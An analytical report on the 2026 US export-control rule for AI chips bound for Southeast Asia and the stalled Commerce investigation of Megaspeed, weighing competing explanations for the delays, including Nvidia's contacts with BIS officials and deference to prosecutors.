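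The government could have listed suspicious companies in Southeast Asia one at a time, but a smuggler can replace a front company within weeks and would have more trouble moving the route out of Malaysia. The commerce secretary can add more countries to the rule after consulting either the secretary of state or the national security adviser (A&O Shearman, *BIS Interim Final Rule*, 2026). Rubio currently holds both jobs, but Commerce Secretary Lutnick or his successor will decide whether to extend the rule to a new smuggling route.

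A company can't get around the limit on renting chips to Chinese customers by splitting the chips between sites or renting through an intermediary. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS counts data centers together if they share computing resources or workloads. Suppose the Malaysian data center's 800 H200 chips stood in two buildings, 400 in each. Each building would have about 6.3 million units of processing performance, well under the threshold of 12 million, but the rule would still apply if both worked on the same job for a Chinese customer. Sellers also have to warn the data center that taking on such customers later would require BIS's permission.

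These limits stretch BIS's authority. The agency used to advise that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. According to WilmerHale, BIS had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers from Congress. Officials who doubted their legal authority would have had an honest reason to wait, but only on the limits on renting. The United States had required licenses for AI chips bound for particular countries since 2022, and adding Malaysia did not require a new law.

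If the president did approve the country limits in May, the delay may have let a large number of smuggled chips reach China. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 works out to about 23,000 smuggled chips a month. At that rate, about 140,000 would have reached China between May and November 2026. The delay probably let through fewer than that, because some smuggling uses other routes and licensing wouldn't have stopped all of it. No one has published a smuggling estimate for 2026.

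### Speed and outside drafting as evidence

BIS released the rule ten days after the Oval Office meeting and listed seven companies eight days after that, too soon for new staff or easier inspections to have been the cause. Waiting had become more politically damaging because Jensen Huang had resigned, Democrats had won both chambers of Congress, and Bessent had complained on television.

The speed is strong evidence that a staff shortage was not the main cause of the delay, though weaker evidence than the dates suggest. No one can write a rule of this length from scratch in ten days. The administration had already drafted two replacements for the AI Diffusion Rule, and Treasury or the council's staff may have been working on this one for months. The ten days therefore cover only the last step, approving and publishing the text. That step takes almost no resources, and the Entity List additions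 had also stopped there.

Reluctance at the top of Commerce is a better explanation than a lack of capacity at BIS for why Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. BIS had lost the director responsible for chip licenses and many of its other experts, so it may have been unable to do the work. But the National Security Council had closed its own technology directorate in 2025, and Treasury doesn't normally write chip rules. If those two could produce a detailed rule, it is hard to believe that BIS, with several hundred employees, couldn't. The press release also names the outside drafters prominently, although agencies usually want the credit for their rules. Commerce may have wanted companies, or Beijing, to know that the rule wasn't its idea.

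The speed also had a drawback, as some of the changes caught companies by surprise, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. BIS is accepting public comments until January 19, 2027, so it may still revise the rule.

The November 23 listings were narrower than the backlog. A Commerce official said the other six companies were all linked to Megaspeed, according to Reuters's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). One of them is Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary. Alibaba said Apex had never diverted restricted chips, called the listing "erroneous" and promised to contest it. Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the listing took effect when BIS put it on public display, two days before formal publication.

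BIS added neither DeepSeek nor CXMT, though the committee had reportedly approved both a year earlier. Under pressure, BIS published what Congress and the cabinet were asking about but did not list the politically sensitive Chinese companies. We would expect this selectivity if officials were still protecting the truce, and it counts against the explanation that BIS had simply been too disorganized to publish anything.

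The new entries also lack a designation called Footnote 4, which extends the restrictions to foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. Chris McGuire argued that without it the listing will do almost nothing to stop Megaspeed from buying Nvidia's processors, most of which TSMC makes in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* replies that another rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made, and that the listing means a required license will probably be refused. On that view, the omission affects only weaker chips. McGuire thought it could be a mistake or a deliberate limit. An understaffed office rushing out a rule could easily make such a mistake, so the omission is weak evidence of motive.

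### Delay against a president's approval

According to the sources, Lutnick and Kessler held up something the president had approved, and it isn't obvious whether to call that policy. They had the power to enforce and chose not to use it. Under Holland's definition, that can be forbearance whatever the president thought, provided they meant to let the violations continue, but it would be the department's policy rather than the government's.

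Trump seems to have allowed the delay. He approved action in May, but it hadn't happened by August. He approved it again, and it still hadn't happened by November. There is no public sign that before November he put the instruction in writing, set a deadline, gave the job to another department or fired Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Either he wasn't paying attention, which is a failure of White House management, or he didn't mind the delay very much. Lutnick reportedly changed Trump's mind in a private meeting. If that meeting came after the May or August approval, Lutnick was following the president's latest wishes, and his colleagues were working from an outdated decision.

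Lutnick could also say that he was defending the president's own policy. Trump had made a truce with Xi, BIS had suspended the Affiliates Rule to keep it, and Lutnick objected in the Oval Office that new controls would break it. Officials often receive conflicting instructions, and it isn't insubordinate to point this out. That defends his objection, but it is a much weaker defense of the delay that continued after Trump overruled him.

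The position is clearer from November 5, when Trump heard both sides and decided, and the drafting went to departments that agreed with him. But the administration didn't abandon the truce. On November 9, between the meeting and the new rule, BIS extended the suspension of the Affiliates Rule. Officials seem to have decided they could limit sales to Southeast Asia while sparing companies in China itself. If so, the choice Lutnick presented between controls and peace with Beijing was false, or at least too stark. The truce expires on January 10, 2027, which will soon test his prediction of a trade war.

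Treasury and the National Security Council have their own dated copies of the drafts, which could help settle how much of the delay Commerce caused. If a finished draft of the country limits existed in May or August, Commerce only had to publish it. If Treasury began writing in October, Commerce had nothing to publish after the first two approvals, and everyone involved would share the blame for the summer's delay.

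## Who halted the Megaspeed investigation, and why

BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List in November 2026, more than two years after a BIS official first inspected the company's equipment. The investigation had stopped in between. The *New York Times* and Bloomberg both report that the Justice Department asked BIS to pause it in the second half of 2025, after Nvidia's general counsel had contacted Kessler and the agents on the case. The dispute is mostly about why Justice asked. The request doesn't easily explain why BIS waited about another year to restrict the company. Prosecutors have announced no charges against Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing.

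### Ownership and purchases

Shilov reports in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* that Megaspeed began in 2023 as the Singapore offshoot of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud computing company with state-backed investors. Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had ties to China. In November 2023 a new Singapore company took Megaspeed over, which on paper put it outside the headquarters rule, and Nvidia reportedly made it an official cloud partner within days.

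The *New York Times* put Megaspeed's purchases at about $2 billion in October 2025, and the Associated Press put them at more than $4 billion a year later. Much of the equipment went to data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia that served Chinese customers remotely.

In 2024, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex, lent money to Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, which pledged its entire business as collateral, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*. The loan gave investigators a reason to ask who would end up with the chips, though it did not by itself bring Megaspeed under the headquarters rule, because a lender isn't a parent company.

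It is also unclear how much power Alice Huang had at Megaspeed. The Commerce and Justice Departments called her its chief executive, but Bloomberg found that she never formally held that title. Singapore's home affairs ministry also calls her a former chief executive, while The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* reports that she was a director from March to November 2023. Megaspeed says she left in August 2025. US officials suspect that she worked for Chinese intelligence. China calls this groundless, and Attorney General Todd Blanche said in November 2026 that the Justice Department had reached no conclusion. Neither the allegation nor her affair with Jensen Huang explains why the export case stalled in 2025, though together they explain why it became front-page news in 2026.

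### The investigation, from 2024 to the pause

According to a joint statement that Commerce and Justice issued on November 16, 2026, BIS opened the inquiry in 2024 after its own monitoring found suspicious activity. That September a BIS official visited a Megaspeed data center in Malaysia to find out why the company was buying so much. Inspectors were worried to find Nvidia hardware still in its original boxes, since Megaspeed could have shipped it elsewhere once they left. They also suspected that some chips had already gone to China, but had no conclusive evidence. This account of the visit comes from three people who spoke to the *New York Times*, as summarized in an Arabic article, *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*.

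In May 2025 BIS asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. On June 24 BIS officers carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed in Singapore. Alice Huang flew in for a voluntary interview with them, according to CBS News' *Singapore held Alice Huang's passport for months*. Singapore's police interviewed her the same day and impounded her passport. They had been investigating Megaspeed and other companies since February over possible false declarations about servers. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June.

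In late summer Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, called Kessler to ask whether BIS had helped Singapore detain her. Bloomberg's sources say it had not, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling*, but the question was reasonable because BIS had requested the interview that brought her to Singapore. Nvidia says Teter didn't know about the affair when he called.

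Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* that Teter also emailed the BIS agents in August to say that Kessler had given Nvidia permission to contact them about the case. The agents declined to meet him. When Teter objected, they forwarded the exchange to Kessler, who told them within hours to keep handling the case by the book.

The agents had not ruled out Nvidia as a subject of the investigation, according to IBTimes UK's *US Suspended Chip-Smuggling Probe Into Firm Linked to Jensen Huang's Alleged Spy*, so they had reason to be careful. A potential suspect that learns what agents have found can prepare its answers, and defense lawyers can later argue that officials compromised the case.

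A Commerce official said that Kessler did not order the agents to share information or tell them to meet Nvidia. This doesn't contradict Teter's email, since Kessler could have let Nvidia approach the agents without requiring them to cooperate.

In the following weeks, Bloomberg's sources say, BIS staff had to send all requests to Nvidia through Kessler or get his approval before contacting the company. The sources say no other company was treated this way. Staff were also told not to mention Megaspeed or Speedmatrix in outside communications. BIS responded that it conducts all enforcement "strictly by the book".

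In late 2025 the Justice Department asked BIS to pause its Megaspeed investigation. Bloomberg's sources say BIS had enough evidence to move forward but has made no progress since.

### Where the accounts conflict

| Question | One account | Another account |
|---|---|---|
| When did Singapore learn of US concerns? | *New York Times*: US officials passed them on after the September 2024 visit | Singapore: June 24, 2025 |
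| Why did Nvidia stop selling to Megaspeed? | Teter, according to Bloomberg's source: bad publicity about Alice Huang, which began in October 2025 | Joint statement: Nvidia had already stopped in June 2025, for reasons not given |
| When did Justice step in? | *Wall Street Journal*: shortly after Teter's August email | Bloomberg: it asked for the pause in late 2025 |
| Was the handover unusual? | *New York Times*: officials found it unusual and concerning | Bloomberg: Justice normally works with BIS on criminal cases |
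| Did Nvidia intervene? | Bloomberg: yes, through Teter's call | Associated Press's source: no |
| Has Singapore finished investigating Megaspeed? | Megaspeed: yes, with no action against it | Singapore: no |

Some of these conflicts may be smaller than they look. The Arabic summary gives no date for the warning to Singapore. If US officials waited until June 2025 to pass on concerns from the previous September, both accounts could be right. Nvidia does not deny contacting officials, so the *Associated Press* source may have meant that Nvidia did not change the outcome. Bloomberg describes cooperation between Justice and BIS as normal, but officials could still have found this handover strange. In the Texas smuggling case, a BIS agent swore to the evidence for the criminal complaint, so prosecutors don't always ask BIS to stop working.

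The dates of Justice's involvement are also compatible with the reported pause, because Justice could have joined the case in late summer and asked for the pause a few months later. The joint statement says that Justice took over after the June check but gives no date. It also omits Teter's contacts with the agents and the pause, according to RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026). The departments said they were commenting on an open case to correct inaccurate reporting, according to Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026). The statement was therefore an obvious place to deny the pause if the reports of it were wrong.

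The two main newspaper accounts are not fully independent, since both relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter, perhaps some of the same ones. The email exchange is stronger evidence than the rest because Commerce has confirmed part of it and investigators can check the messages. Only Bloomberg's sources described the order to go through Kessler, and Bloomberg did not report who gave it.

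### What Nvidia's sales ban covered

Nvidia says it cut off all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025. But according to Malaysian trade records, Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 processors, then Nvidia's most advanced chips, in November 2025. The shipment was worth about $787 million, or roughly $45,000 a chip.

The chips may have come from server makers that did not have to follow Nvidia's list, or from orders placed before June. RedState reports that McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, asked whether the ban covered Speedmatrix and another affiliate, PT Megaspeed International. Bloomberg also found that Megaspeed was still an official Nvidia cloud partner in November 2026, a status Nvidia generally withdraws from companies it stops dealing with.

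Nvidia also told Bloomberg in mid-November 2025 that it had asked the US government whether it had to stop doing business with Megaspeed, and that the answer was no. If Nvidia asked before June, it may have cut Megaspeed off despite being told it didn't have to. If it asked later, it is harder to understand why it needed to ask. It would help to know who answered and whether they had consulted the agents, who by then suspected that chips were going to China. BIS could require a license by sending Nvidia a letter, as it had already done for other sales.

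Nvidia had been counting Megaspeed's chips itself. Its staff visited 12 facilities owned by eight companies in three Southeast Asian countries, and Nvidia sent the results to BIS. It told Bloomberg in mid-November 2025 that everything was where it should be. Bloomberg compared Nvidia's figures with trade records and found that Nvidia had undercounted the chips its partners sold to Megaspeed by 50,000. Nvidia replied in December that it had since checked other Megaspeed warehouses and found the missing hardware there, but declined to say how much. Two of the eight data center operators that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg they did not have Megaspeed's equipment.

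BIS agents would normally have asked Nvidia about gaps like these. The reported order required them to get Kessler's approval first, and they had stopped work by the end of the year. The order may therefore have done more practical harm than Teter's request for a meeting, which the agents refused.

### Singapore's requests for help

According to The Straits Times, Singapore's home affairs ministry says that the companies under investigation sent servers through Singapore to Malaysia. The police wanted to know whether the servers had gone on to another country, contrary to what the companies had declared. To find out, they needed records from the server maker Super Micro, which they say gave limited cooperation. They raised this with US authorities on July 7, 2025, and from September repeatedly asked the Justice Department and the FBI for assistance, but the ministry says it received little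 help.

A source told CBS News that officials in Washington were "not forthcoming". The police eventually concluded that they did not have enough evidence that Alice Huang had committed offenses over the declarations. They returned her passport on February 26, 2026, eight months after taking it, and she left the country that day. They also gave her a stern warning and barred her from returning, because they judged that she had given inaccurate information to play down her role at Megaspeed. Around August 2026, according to Bloomberg's source, Teter told a White House official that Huang was less important at the company than she made herself out to be.

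Singapore sent the unanswered requests to Justice and the FBI, so it is hard to blame Commerce for the lack of a reply. Federal prosecutors in New York, who charged people linked to Super Micro in March 2026, may have been reluctant to share evidence about the company with a foreign police force while they built that case. That would be a reasonable precaution, but Singapore closed its investigation of Alice Huang without evidence it had asked for.

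Those records might also help show whether Megaspeed violated US export rules. Singaporean investigators suspect that "some or all" of the servers went on to China, another source told CBS News. The *New York Times* has reported that the chips stayed in Malaysian data centers and that Chinese customers rented them, which was generally legal at the time. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, says there is no sign that anyone re-exported them. Warren said at a December hearing that Megaspeed's chips were reportedly turning up in a data center project in Shanghai (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

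### Why Megaspeed stayed off the Entity List

BIS could have restricted Megaspeed without proving any of this. In October 2025, Republican Senator Tom Cotton asked Lutnick to investigate the company, according to Freedom Bunker's blog post *Megablacklisted* (2026). Axios's sources, cited in Inquisitr's *Scott Bessent blames Commerce for not blacklisting Megaspeed*, said White House and intelligence officials began pressing Lutnick and his advisers to act that autumn. Blacklisting the company then might have stopped the $787 million shipment in November.

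Bessent said in November 2026 that Treasury, State, Defense and the US Trade Representative had for months favored adding Megaspeed to the Entity List, but that "Commerce has the pen". Of those four, only State and Defense vote on additions, so they would also have needed Energy's support to outvote Commerce. Nobody has reported Energy's position. If Energy agreed, the delay would resemble the cases in which the committee reportedly approved companies that Commerce then never listed.

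Bessent reportedly asked Lutnick in the White House Situation Room why Megaspeed wasn't on the list. Axios's sources say Lutnick replied, "I don't know. I'll look into it." Another source doubted this answer, because Lutnick had allegedly resisted action after personally receiving a memo from Rubio about Megaspeed. Commerce says the conversation never happened, and Bessent has declined to discuss it. The Associated Press cites a separate Axios report that Lutnick received a classified memo in spring 2026 about Jensen Huang's relationship with a suspected spy. If so, he was personally warned about Nvidia's link to Megaspeed at least five months before the listing.

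### What Huang told Congress

Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12, 2026, and the board reinstated him 11 days later. On December 1 he answered questions under oath from members of two House committees for nearly 12 hours in a closed session. Representative Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, said Huang acknowledged that some American AI chips had been diverted to China but did not specifically say that Nvidia's were among them, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). Mast said the answers he heard most often were "I do not recall" and "I don't know".

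Huang also testified that he had regularly deleted messages on his phone apps, including messages with Trump, and promised to keep such messages from then on. Some evidence about Nvidia's access to the White House may therefore be gone. Emails between Nvidia and BIS should be easier to recover, since the government has its own copies.

At the public Senate hearing on December 3, Huang said he believed Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a customer it thought was sending them to China or would do so, according to Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026). The legal definition of knowledge is broader than belief because it includes awareness of a high probability. His statement also covers only Nvidia's direct customers, while many of Megaspeed's chips came through other companies. Even if the statement is true, it does not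 settle whether Nvidia met its legal obligations.

Teter is the more important witness on why BIS stopped. The House committees scheduled a closed session with him for December 2, and he could have told them what he asked Kessler, whether Kessler allowed him to contact the agents, and whether he knew about the pause.

### Testing the explanations at each step

The table shows how well four explanations fit each step. The ratings assume that the reported events took place.

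| Step | Deference to prosecutors | Favor to Nvidia | Overload | Foreign limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight months from the Malaysian visit to the request for Nvidia's records | Poor | Poor | Good | Possible |
| Order to send Nvidia requests through Kessler | Poor | Good | Poor | Poor |
| Pause in late 2025 | Good | Indirect at most | Poor | Poor |
| Little help for Singapore | Good | Poor | Possible | Poor |
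| No Entity List addition until November 2026 | Poor | Possible | Poor | Poor |

A shortage of agents may explain the slow start. Each agent had about two dozen cases, and in September 2024 the inspectors had suspicions but no proof. They also struggled to trace boxed servers that had left Malaysia. But BIS then made the request for records and carried out the Singapore check within about two months, so neither obstacle stopped the investigation for good. Singapore even wanted more cooperation than Washington gave it.

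Deference to prosecutors is an ordinary explanation for the pause. Prosecutors often ask an agency to suspend its own case so that its filings don't reveal their evidence to a suspect. Under the five-year limit, the Justice Department has until late 2028 to charge violations committed in late 2023, so a year without charges is not surprising.

Nvidia may have caused the pause without asking for it. Some Justice officials worried that Nvidia's contact with Kessler, who leads BIS, "had tainted the investigation", according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026). If that is why Justice took over the case, BIS lost it because Nvidia had approached Kessler, whether or not he did anything for the company. A favor to Nvidia is a less likely reason for the pause, because a criminal inquiry outside Lutnick's department is more dangerous to the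 company than a civil one inside it. NDTV Profit's *US Commerce Probe Into Megaspeed Halted After Nvidia Intervened* cautions that the sequence of events doesn't prove Nvidia's outreach caused the transfer.

**Favor to Nvidia.** The order to go through Kessler is the strongest evidence of special treatment. Kessler reportedly wanted to approve most things at BIS, which could explain the order but not why it applied only to Nvidia. He may also have wanted to prevent leaks after Teter's email, which would fit the ban on mentioning Megaspeed. But sending every request through Kessler would have been an odd way to prevent leaks, since Nvidia's lawyer had just called him.

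Nvidia and officials spoke often, which makes a single call less revealing. Three sources said Teter spoke to senior officials, including Lutnick, several times a day, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*. Nvidia's lobbying spending rose from $90,000 in 2022 to nearly $5 million in 2025. In January 2026, Semafor reported, Teter invoked Trump on a call with more than a dozen officials about conditions for H200 sales. According to Freedom Bunker, he called a requirement to identify cloud customers before shipping a deal-killer, and Nvidia tried to raise the order size that triggered closer vetting from a few thousand chips to tens of thousands. BIS said agencies routinely discuss license conditions with companies. Lobbying over future rules is ordinary, but asking the head of BIS about an investigation in which Nvidia might be a subject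 is much harder to defend as routine.

Deference to prosecutors can't easily explain why Commerce waited so long to list Megaspeed. Secrecy was not a good reason to wait, because the company knew of the investigation by June 2025 and newspapers had reported it by October. An open criminal case doesn't prevent a listing either, since Commerce listed Megaspeed while Justice was still investigating. Prosecutors might have asked Commerce to wait and later changed their minds, but nobody has reported such a request, and the two departments' joint statement neither mentioned one nor gave a reason for the delay.

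The remaining explanation is that Commerce's leaders chose to halt the investigation, whatever their motive. Axios's sources say Lutnick feared escalating the trade war with China, and the timing fits, because the truce began the same autumn that officials started pressing him. A wish to protect Nvidia's sales would have produced the same delay. Nvidia says it had already stopped selling to Megaspeed. If so, a listing would have cost it little in direct sales, but it could still have lost sales through the server makers that supplied Megaspeed.
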